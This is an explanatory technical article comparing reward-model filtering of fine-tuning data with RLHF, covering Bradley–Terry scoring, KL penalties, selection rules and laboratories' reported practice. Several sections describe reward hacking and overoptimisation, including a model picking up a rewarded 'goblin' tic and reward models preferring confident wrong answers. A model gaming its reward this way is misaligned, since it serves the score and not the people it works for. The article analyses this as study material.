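# Using a reward model only to filter training data, not as an optimisation signal

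## Reward models, fine-tuning and RLHF

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how highly people would rate the answer. AI companies use reward models late in the training of assistants such as ChatGPT, once a language model can write fluent text but does not yet reliably write the answers its users want. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the language model to write answers that score higher. In filter-only use, developers use the scores to choose which examples go into an ordinary training set, and they do not use the reward model after that.

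Suppose a laboratory has a language model that answers medical questions passably, 10,000 patients' questions to train on, and a reward model trained on doctors' judgements of earlier answers. It can use RLHF to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Or it can have the language model write twenty answers to each question, keep the highest-scoring one, and fine-tune the model on the 10,000 selected answers as though doctors had written them. Filtering is simpler to run, and staff can read the dataset before training. It may also reduce the harm from the reward model's mistakes, because the score only chooses among answers the language model could already write. How much it does so depends on how each method changes the language model's probabilities.

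### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt $x$. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each answer is sampled separately from this distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Training changes the model's parameters $\theta$, which shifts probability from some answers to others.

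Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does this with a fixed set $D$ of prompts and example answers. It looks for the parameters that make those answers as likely as possible:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;=\; \max_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\,\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to answer $y$, and $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token. Because of the logarithm, raising an example answer's probability from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 40% to 80%. The sum usually leaves out the prompt's tokens, so the model learns how to respond and not how to ask, as Nathan Lambert puts it in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF.

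This formula contains no score. It treats excellent and barely acceptable answers in $D$ the same, so any judgement about quality has to be made earlier, when choosing what to include in $D$. The formula also contains no bad examples, so an answer outside $D$ loses probability only indirectly, as the answers in $D$ gain it. The online RLHF Book that accompanies the lecture counts this as a real difference from RLHF, which also gives the model negative feedback about the kinds of answer to avoid.

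### Learning a score from comparisons

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, because most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the recipe OpenAI used for InstructGPT, which later work treats as standard. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, and the reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts.

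To turn pairs into scores, developers assume a formula for how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in its modern form:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher than another wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores three points higher wins about 95%. The reward model is typically a language model whose last layer, which produces token probabilities, is replaced by a layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts the model to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer people preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The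 reward model is frozen if the developers fix its parameters after training and before scoring begins.

A reward model's predicted preferences depend only on the differences between its scores for responses to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves these predictions unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts. This is a problem for a filtering rule such as "keep everything above 2", which assumes that a score of 2 means the same quality on every prompt, because nothing in the training loss ensures that it does.

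The score is also only a proxy for the quality the laboratory wants to measure. Some of the error comes from disagreement among human raters. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so even a model that perfectly imitated one contractor would often disagree with another. Reward models also add their own errors. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with human verdicts on pairs that had a clear winner. The public model picked the human favourite in 57% of coding pairs and 71% of mathematics pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The proprietary model picked it in 74% and 88%.

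Systematic errors in a reward model are more worrying than random ones, because a language model can learn the pattern behind them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then leading a major benchmark, for such errors. When they put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of a correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five also tended to score a confident wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. An older reward model favoured long answers, whereas several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, overcorrected, penalising length enough to rank some short wrong answers above long correct ones.

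### RLHF as a loop

RLHF starts from a reference model, which is the language model before RLHF, usually after SFT. In each round, the current model writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then updates the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. The classic choice is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can go. The updated model writes answers in the next round.

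*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against thinking of RLHF as SFT with a different loss, because RLHF's training data change with the model, unlike the fixed examples in SFT. The thousandth batch comes from a model that 999 updates have already moved towards high scores, while a frozen reward model is still based on comparisons between answers from earlier models. Developers can collect new comparisons during training, and OpenAI's recipe allowed for this, but most of InstructGPT's comparison data came from models that had been through SFT only.

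To keep the model from wandering too far, the standard objective subtracts a penalty from the score:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

In words: expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, averaged over prompts. KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

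$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the reference model gives each half the time. If training doesn't change these probabilities, the divergence is zero. If training raises the probability of A to 90%, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37 nats. If the trained model always answers A, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. That divergence would be larger if the reference model rarely answered A. At 1% of the time, for example, it would be $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats.

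The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty for each nat of divergence from the starting model. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point but leaves it less free to raise the score. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, because training without it might collapse the model onto a single high-scoring answer.

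One can solve this objective exactly, at least on paper. The best distribution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. So the optimum is the reference distribution, with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. In the even two-answer case, let A score one point more than B. With $\beta=1$ the optimum gives A 73% of the time, and with $\beta=0.25$ it gives A 98% of the time. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, since the sum runs over every possible answer, and the RLHF loop is a way of approaching the same distribution by trial and error.

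Under this formula, an answer that the reference model would never give stays at probability zero however well it scores, but a very rare answer can become very likely. Suppose the reference model gives a certain answer once in a million draws, that answer scores two points more than all the others, and $\beta=0.1$. The factor $e^{20}$ is about 485 million, and at the optimum the model gives that answer 99.8% of the time. The KL divergence from the reference model is then nearly 14 nats, so the penalty is about 1.4 points, less than the two-point gain. This is a valuable result if the answer really is better, but if the two points come from a flaw in the reward model, training has exploited that flaw and the penalty was too small to prevent it.

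### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rule instead of doing the task. In overoptimisation, true quality falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define it in much the same way. Many authors use the two terms interchangeably, though a model can pick up a rewarded quirk without its answers getting worse overall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat overoptimisation as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

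A better reward model would help, but only up to a point. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that when training may choose among all possible randomised policies (rules for how to act), this holds only if the proxy or the true reward is constant, and a constant reward is useless as a guide. For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs do exist. The theorem does not settle anything about particular language models, but it suggests that how far training can change the policy matters as well as how accurate the score is.

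OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the effects of a small flaw in a reward signal spread. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced this to the reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the signal tended to score answers mentioning goblins or gremlins above other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Mentions also increased in answers written without the Nerdy prompt, and staff found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5.

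This was mild reward hacking, but it does not demonstrate overoptimisation, because OpenAI reports no accompanying fall in the quality of the answers. The case is relevant to filter-only use because OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which model-written answers carry a rewarded tic into later SFT, even though SFT has no reward in its training objective. To fix this, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of the training data.

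It is therefore unclear whether filtering is distinct from optimisation. Lambert describes fine-tuning on the best-scoring answers as "just filtered supervised learning", and in the same lecture lists it as the optimisation step that RL will later replace. Both descriptions seem fair. The practical questions are how a laboratory turns scores into a dataset, and at what point choosing data becomes optimising the reward indirectly. For a single round of filtering, the questions are how far it can move the model and whether it favours good answers or the reward model's errors. Laboratories often repeat the procedure with the newly trained model, which raises the question of whether many small steps lead to the same result as RLHF. Two further questions are whether dropping a bad answer teaches a model something different from penalising it, and what can go unnoticed in data that a reward model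 has approved.

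## How a reward model filters a dataset

A laboratory chooses prompts, samples candidate responses, scores them with the reward model, selects some, fine-tunes a model on those and tests the result. *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF Book, describes the method as very common but poorly documented, with no standard implementation. The choice of selection rule matters more than it might seem.

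### From prompts to a fine-tuned model

The simplest source of prompts is the laboratory's existing SFT set, though Lambert warns that reusing all of them can cause some overfitting. The language model then writes several candidate responses to each prompt. NVIDIA's software tutorial, *Model Alignment by Rejection Sampling*, uses eight. For Llama 3, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

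The candidates must differ from one another for the reward model to be useful in choosing between them. Developers control this variation mainly through the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1, the language model draws each token with the probability it has computed, and higher temperatures flatten those probabilities. If the model gives two possible tokens 90% and 10%, a temperature of 1.3 changes that to about 84% and 16%. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta compared temperatures by the highest reward-model score among up to 100 candidates. For a model already trained with RLHF, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 with 10 to 100 candidates. The best temperature shifted during training, so Meta had to keep adjusting it. This test used only the reward model's scores, so it doesn't show whether people would also have preferred the answers sampled at those temperatures.

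Next, the frozen reward model scores every candidate. In the medical example, the 200,000 scores (twenty answers to each of 10,000 questions) form a table with one row per question. The laboratory applies its selection rule to this table and fine-tunes on the chosen answers with the ordinary SFT loss.

The last step is evaluation, for which the laboratory needs something other than the reward model that chose the data. That reward model gave the selected answers high scores, so a model trained to imitate them will probably score well too, whether or not its answers are better. Meta used its reward models to compare versions of Llama 2 during development, then checked the main versions with GPT-4 and human raters. Llama 2's lead over ChatGPT was smaller when GPT-4 judged than when the reward models did, although the latest version still won more than 60% of the comparisons GPT-4 judged.

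A model may score better after fine-tuning even if the selection didn't help, because extra training on any reasonable answers might have had the same effect. The code that accompanies Lambert's chapter controls for this by fine-tuning one model on the answers that the reward model ranks highest and another on answers picked at random from the same candidates, then comparing how many school mathematics problems each gets exactly right. If the first model doesn't do better, either the reward model doesn't rank good answers above bad ones on those problems or the candidates gave it too little to choose from.

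The choice of reward model measurably affects how well the fine-tuned model performs. *C2* (2026) had two reward models each pick the best of eight answers per prompt, then fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on each selection. Qwen3-8B won 42.1% of comparisons on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 when trained on the better reward model's selection, and 39.9% when trained on the other's. On Arena-Hard, a harder chat benchmark, it won 72.6% and 70.4% respectively.

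### Selection rules

Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt. (The name also refers to a technique used after training, in which a system writes n answers to a user's question and shows only the best.) Another rule pools the candidates for all prompts and keeps the k highest-scoring ones. Threshold filtering keeps every candidate above a fixed score.

Suppose a language model writes four candidates for each of three prompts. Prompt A's candidates score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, prompt B's score 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and prompt C's score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The three rules give quite different training sets:

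| Rule | Kept from A | Kept from B | Kept from C | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four per prompt | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Top three overall | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | none | none | 0.80 |
| Threshold of 0.55 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | none | 0.6 | 0.75 |

Taking the top three overall gives the highest average score, but all three examples are answers to prompt A. Best-of-n covers all three prompts, but it keeps an answer to B that scored only 0.5 and discards two answers to A that scored higher. The threshold falls between the two, with three quarters of its examples from A.

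Only the differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful, as Rafailov and colleagues pointed out, so B's lower scores don't show that its answers are worse. Adding 0.5 to all of B's scores would preserve those differences, and best-of-n selection would still keep the same answers. But the top three overall would then contain two answers to B and one to A, and the threshold would keep all four answers to B, including the one that originally scored 0.1.

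This is less of a problem when an automatic checker does the scoring, since a correct answer gets full marks on any prompt. Laboratories then often keep correct answers up to a limit. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about weather data, researchers kept at most two correct attempts per question, preferring those with fewer code errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), the model keeps answering a prompt until one answer passes the filter, and the researchers drop the prompt after five failures.

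### How filtering changes the mix of prompts

Filtering answers can also change which prompts a model trains on. If a share $p(x)$ of the $n$ candidates for prompt $x$ pass, threshold filtering keeps $n\,p(x)$ of them on average. A prompt with a 90% acceptance rate therefore supplies nine times as many examples, on average, as one with a 10% acceptance rate. The second prompt may not supply any. The chance that all its candidates fail is $0.9^4$, or about 66%, with four candidates and about 4% with thirty.

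These losses can be large. *VAM* (2026) had two language models suggest moves in 100,000 chess positions and kept only the suggestions that matched a known solution. This left 45,806 examples from the smaller model and 71,181 from the larger one, so at least 54% of the positions had no example from the smaller model and at least 28% had none from the larger one. The missing positions were presumably the harder ones, where the models had most to learn.

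The mix can also shift in ways that are harder to spot. *CacheRL* (2026) concerns an agent that answers questions by calling software tools. Its developers had GPT-5 grade 1,527 example runs and kept the 673 that scored at least three out of five for answer quality. The kept runs averaged 1.5 tool calls, compared with 8.1 in the original training data. Training a model on the kept runs alone reduced its tool-calling rate from 83% to 52%. The filter was only part of the cause, because the developers had already limited the source of these runs to tasks with five calls or fewer. Still, the answer-quality scores would not have revealed the shift. Combining the kept runs with the original data restored the variety of tool calls and preserved the improvement in quality.

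Some developers use the acceptance rate to control the mix of prompts. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes sampling at least four answers per prompt and keeping only prompts with at least two correct and two wrong answers. With exactly four samples, this keeps only prompts that the model gets right half the time. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), on models for robots, describes a looser filter that excludes prompts with no correct answers and limits the number of prompts with only correct answers.

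The mix of prompts can matter more than the size of the dataset. In *GLM-4.5* (2025), the Chinese company Zhipu AI reports that it removed the half of its prompts with the shortest responses, because it took longer responses as a sign of harder problems. Results in mathematics and science improved by 2% to 4%, even though the model trained on half as much data. Generating four responses for each of the remaining prompts added another 1% to 2%.

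### Why it is called rejection sampling

Most technical reports call this procedure rejection sampling, or rejection-sampling fine-tuning, after an older statistical method for sampling from a distribution that is hard to sample from directly. The statistical method draws samples from an easier distribution and accepts or rejects each one at random, with a probability calculated so that the accepted samples follow the hard distribution exactly.

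The optimum of the RLHF objective, $\pi^*$, is one such hard distribution. To sample from it, one could draw answers from the reference model and accept each with probability

$$a(x,y) = e^{\,(r(x,y)-r_{\max}(x))/\beta}$$

where $r_{\max}(x)$ is the highest score that any answer to the prompt can get. Suppose that this maximum is 0.9 for prompt A and that $\beta$ is 0.25. The method would always accept the answer that scores 0.9. It would accept the 0.8 answer 67% of the time, the 0.7 answer 45% of the time and the 0.2 answer 6% of the time. A poor answer sometimes gets through, as it should, because $\pi^*$ gives poor answers some probability too.

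Laboratories that filter training data usually replace the random decision with a fixed rule. Threshold filtering is a special case of the statistical method, in which the acceptance probability is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. The accepted answers follow the reference model's distribution with everything below the threshold removed. Best-of-n selection doesn't fit the statistical definition, because whether an answer is kept depends on the other answers the model wrote. The 0.7 answer to prompt A is rejected here, but it would be kept if the other three candidates had lower scores.

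### Whose answers the filter selects

In the medical example, filtering might limit the damage from a faulty reward model because the laboratory's model trains on its own answers. This protection is lost if people or another model wrote the text. The filter may then let through an answer that the model in training would almost never have given, and SFT will teach the model to give it.

Developers often train a model on another model's filtered answers, especially when the model being trained is small. Meta sampled candidates only from the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the smaller ones on the selected answers. *Marathoner* (2026) had the much larger Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 computer tasks, then fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter model on the 40,820 runs that passed every test. NVIDIA took its reasoning data from several outside models, according to *Nemotron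 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Kimi K3 wrote solutions in mathematics and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote proofs, and GLM-5.2 wrote answers to programming contests.

In an intermediate case, the writer and the learner start as the same base model, but the writer goes through reinforcement learning before it produces the data. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a model with reinforcement learning, had it write candidates, filtered them, and fine-tuned the original base model on what remained. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) follows the same pattern, with four candidates per question and about a million examples after filtering. Ordinary SFT can therefore give the learner habits that the writer acquired through reinforcement learning.

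Training a model on its own answers can also harm it if nobody filters them. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on runs for 1,181 tasks, once with filtering and once without. The model's average over five benchmarks was 0.405 before fine-tuning. It fell to 0.205 with unfiltered runs and rose to 0.421 with filtered ones. On SWE-Bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, the unfiltered version dropped from 0.608 to 0.090. Nearly all the filter's benefit in this experiment came from preventing damage, since the filtered version gained only 0.016 over the original model and did slightly worse on two of the five benchmarks.

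### What laboratories have documented

Laboratories' reports describe three kinds of scorer. The first is a trained reward model like those described in the previous section. The second is a judge model, a general-purpose language model with written instructions for grading answers. The third is an automatic checker, a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs tests on code.

Meta used trained reward models to select training data for Llama 2 and Llama 3. The first four RLHF versions of Llama 2 used best-of-n selection alone, and Meta added PPO afterwards. At first, Meta trained each version only on answers selected from the previous version's output. By the third version, the model had become worse at writing rhyming poems, though it was improving overall. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training set, which it says fixed the problem.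 For Llama 3, Meta usually sampled answers from the best model of the previous round and used the reward model to choose one per prompt.

DeepSeek moved away from this approach for problems with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and programming, then filtering their answers to make SFT data for the final model. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones. It checked answers with rules where possible and otherwise had DeepSeek-V3 judge them against a reference answer. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. Another 200,000 examples covered writing, translation and other general tasks, and were partly reused from DeepSeek-V3's training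 data. DeepSeek used its trained reward models for helpfulness and safety in reinforcement learning, not to select these reasoning examples.

Zhipu AI filtered training data for GLM-4.5 with correctness checks for questions that had an objective answer and trained reward models for subjective ones. Its later *GLM-5* (2026) describes reusing reward functions from reinforcement learning to filter data for presentation slides, with criteria such as whether a slide's code compiles.

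Developers can also combine scorers within a single example. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a software agent proposes several actions at each step, and a language model acting as a reward model uses a written rubric to pick the most promising one. The finished run enters the training set only if it passes an automatic check.

*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese research consortium, describes post-training without reinforcement learning. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b generated reasoning and answers for most of the prompts, then graded them from one to five for accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality. The consortium removed badly formatted samples and questions about the model itself, then kept only responses with full marks on every criterion.

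Acceptance rates differ widely:

| Report | Task | Scorer | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VAM* | Chess moves | Automatic checker | 5.7% (smaller model), 8.9% (larger model) |
| *Zephyrus-R1* | Weather questions | Automatic checker | 31.7% (smaller model), 55.0% (larger model), before the limit of two per question |
| *CacheRL* | Tool use | Judge model | 44% |
| *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | Mathematics problems from one NVIDIA dataset | Judge model | 54% to 72% |
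| *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | Questions from the largest of three Wikipedia-based datasets | Judge model | 83% to 96% |

The ranges for LLM-jp-4 are the shares left after all three filters, across three settings for how much the model reasons. Best-of-n selection keeps one of every n candidates, so Meta, which generated 10 to 30 per prompt for Llama 3, would have kept between 3% and 10%.

A low acceptance rate can come from a hard task or a weaker model rather than a strict filter. Chess puzzles are hard for small language models, and both *VAM* and *Zephyrus-R1* accepted more from the larger of their two models under the same rules. A high rate doesn't guarantee good data either, since the LLM-jp-4 judge graded its own answers and may have been lenient towards its own style.

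Filters can also select responses by criteria unrelated to correctness, such as length. When a question had more than two acceptable attempts, *Zephyrus-R1* used brevity as one of its tie-breakers. NVIDIA, by contrast, removed every response shorter than 5,000 tokens from its reasoning data for Nemotron 3.5 so that the model would learn from longer chains of reasoning. Two filters could therefore mark the same answers correct and still produce models that reason at different lengths.

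## Where filtering ends and reward optimisation begins

Meta labelled the first four tuned versions of Llama 2 as RLHF, although it made them with best-of-n selection and ordinary fine-tuning. Another laboratory could call the same work data filtering, and readers would then probably assume that the model never trained against the reward model's score. Checking that assumption requires looking at how the score is used during training.

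### Four tests for filter-only use

A laboratory uses a reward model only as a filter if it meets four conditions:

1. The score affects the training loss only by keeping or dropping examples.
2. Rejected answers have no effect on the update.
3. The laboratory does not sample the updated model and score its answers to guide further training.
4. The reward model is frozen.

When a reward model is used only to filter, an answer that scored 0.9 counts no more in training than one that scored 0.6, as long as both are kept. Duplicating high-scoring examples can give them more weight without changing the loss formula. In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and Springenberg (2025) pooled the top 10%, top 5% and top 2% of their examples, so the top 2% appeared three times. They still used the plain supervised fine-tuning loss, but each example now had a weight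 of one, two or three, depending on its score. On three simulated-robot datasets of mixed quality, this gave better results than weighting the examples equally, though each gain was only about as large as the variation between runs.

Rejected answers still lose probability indirectly, but deleting them before fine-tuning would not change the result. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain what a laboratory gains and loses by leaving them out. If it instead gave rejected answers a reward of −1 and kept training on the same samples, the objective would have no upper limit, because the model could always improve it by making a rejected answer even less likely. Without safeguards, the model would eventually break down. Leaving out the rejected answers removes this danger, but it also keeps the model closer to the distribution that produced the samples,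 which limits how much the model can improve before the laboratory has to sample again.

A laboratory may still score the updated model's answers to see whether training worked. If it acts on those scores, even in a small way, it has started optimising for reward. For example, releasing the highest-scoring of twenty saved versions of a model is best-of-n selection applied to models instead of answers.

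### What a frozen reward model secures

A frozen reward model gives an answer the same score every time, apart from small numerical differences between machines. In the medical example, an auditor could therefore rescore the 200,000 stored candidates and check that the laboratory kept the ones it said it kept. The auditor could also look for flaws in the reward model by scoring answers the laboratory never considered. Fine-tuning changes only the language model's parameters, so it cannot alter the reward model.

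These benefits depend on the grading staying fixed. If another company hosts the judge model, that company may replace it without notice. Even an unchanged judge can grade the same answer differently if it samples its verdicts, so the laboratory needs to save the grades as well as the model. When a language model grades its own answers, the scorer is frozen only if the laboratory keeps grading with the old copy after each update.

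Freezing the reward model doesn't correct its errors. If it undervalues hedged answers, like the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, it will keep rejecting good but cautious ones, and fine-tuning on the rest will train the language model to sound more certain. Adding prompts wouldn't help, because the reward model would undervalue hedged answers on all of them.

RLHF normally uses a frozen reward model too, so freezing is not enough to make something a filter.

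### The argument that filtering is optimisation

A sceptic might say that the four conditions describe how a laboratory organises its work and not what the model learns. The argument runs:

- Fine-tuning a model on its own high-scoring answers raises its expected score.
- Training that raises a model's expected score optimises that score.
- Therefore, filtering optimises the score.

The mathematics gives the opening premise good support. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm in reinforcement learning, samples answers from the current model and changes the parameters in the direction

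$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward and the gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the change in parameters that most quickly makes answer $y$ more likely. Now let $R$ be 1 for answers that pass a filter and 0 for the rest. If the laboratory samples $N$ answers and keeps $N_+$ of them, its estimate of the gradient is

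$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)=\frac{N_+}{N}\left[\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{kept}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the SFT update on the kept answers. The factor in front is the acceptance rate, which changes the size of the step but not its direction. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves this identity. So when a model trains on its own filtered answers, the first SFT step points in the same direction as a reinforcement learning step with a pass-or-fail reward.

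Best-of-$n$ selection has no fixed pass mark, so an answer's average reward over many draws is the probability that it beats $n-1$ other answers from the reference model. An answer better than 90% of them has an average reward of $0.9^3$, or 0.73, when $n$ is 4, and $0.9^{19}$, or 0.14, when $n$ is 20.

At the first training step, ignoring rejected answers makes no difference on average, even though many reinforcement learning algorithms push those answers down. These algorithms subtract the average reward, so with a 75% acceptance rate a kept answer counts as +0.25 and a rejected one as −0.75. But Le Roux and colleagues note that subtracting a constant does not change the expected update while the samples come from the current model, as they do at the first step.

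### Where the two methods part

The two methods diverge once the model has changed, because SFT keeps training on answers that the old model wrote. Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with two levers. The left lever pays 1 on half of its pulls, the right lever always pays 1, and the reference model picks each equally often. Filtering out the failures leaves twice as many right pulls as left pulls. A model that imitates this dataset pulls right two thirds of the time and earns 5/6 on average, compared with 3/4 for the reference model and 1 for always pulling right.

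SFT stops changing the model before reinforcement learning would. Suppose the model has a single parameter, the log-odds of pulling right. At the start, the slope of the expected reward is 0.125. The SFT slope is 0.167, and multiplying it by the acceptance rate of 0.75 also gives 0.125, as the identity requires. Once the model pulls right two thirds of the time, it matches its data, so the SFT slope is zero. The slope of the expected reward is still 0.11, so reinforcement learning would keep raising that share.

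The same thing happens with any filtered dataset. Let $q(y\mid x)$ be the share of the kept examples for a prompt that consist of answer $y$. Then the SFT update for that prompt is equivalent to a policy-gradient update with the reward

$$R_{\text{SFT}}(x,y)=\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

This reward shrinks as the model gives the answer more often. Once the model matches the dataset, every answer has a reward of 1, so favouring one answer over another doesn't raise the expected reward. Under RLHF without a KL penalty, an answer's reward stays the same however often the model gives it.

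*GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) derives the version of this formula for a single demonstrated answer, where the reward is one divided by the answer's probability, and uses it to explain why SFT can be unstable on unfamiliar text. The formula also shows that the simple identity fails when another model wrote the data. If an answer makes up 10% of the kept examples but the learner would produce it only 0.1% of the time, its effective reward is 100, even though the filter only marked it as a pass.

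Qin and Springenberg express the relationship as a lower bound. For any positive number $u$, $u\ge 1+\log u$. Applying this to the ratio between the new model's probability and the reference model's gives

$$J(\theta)\;\ge\;p\left(1+\mathbb{E}_{\text{kept}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $J(\theta)$ is the new model's expected pass-or-fail reward and $p$ is the reference model's acceptance rate. The only part of the right-hand side that training can change is the average log-probability of the kept answers, which is exactly what SFT maximises. In the lever example, the two sides are:

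| Share of right pulls | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (reference model) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 67% (after SFT) | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.995 | 0.11 |

The two sides are equal at the reference model, so any model with a higher lower bound than the reference model must also have a higher expected reward. This strongly supports the claim that filtering raises the pass rate, but the argument assumes that the model learns the kept distribution as a whole. A model that memorises 10,000 training answers may do no better on new questions.

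The bound becomes looser as the model moves away from the reference. In the lever example, the bound falls after 67% while the expected reward keeps rising. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) also says that the bound loosens, but states it without its constant terms. That version gives very little information, because its right-hand side can never be positive and the expected reward can never be negative.

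The levers give rewards at random, whereas a frozen reward model always gives the same answer the same score. A model that perfectly copied the distribution of kept answers would therefore pass the filter every time. But real models learn general habits. A habit such as recommending a test before asking about symptoms might pass on only half the questions, so it would behave like the left lever.

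### Why the distinction still matters

Writing filtering as a policy gradient doesn't show that it is the same as RLHF. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes all SFT as a policy-gradient method in which every example has an advantage of 1 (the advantage measures how much better an action is than the average one). This description covers fine-tuning on a medical textbook that no reward model has scored, so an update can be written as a policy gradient without optimising a reward model. The paper's own method borrows PPO's limit on the size of updates, yet the paper says the method is not policy-gradient reinforcement learning, because it trains on a fixed dataset.

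The weaker premise is that raising the expected score counts as optimising it. This is loosely true, and a laboratory that filters does want higher scores. But the worry about RLHF is that training keeps adjusting the model in response to the score until the model exploits the reward model's errors. Filtering differs in how much information about the score reaches the model, and in whether the search for high-scoring outputs adapts to what the reward model favours.

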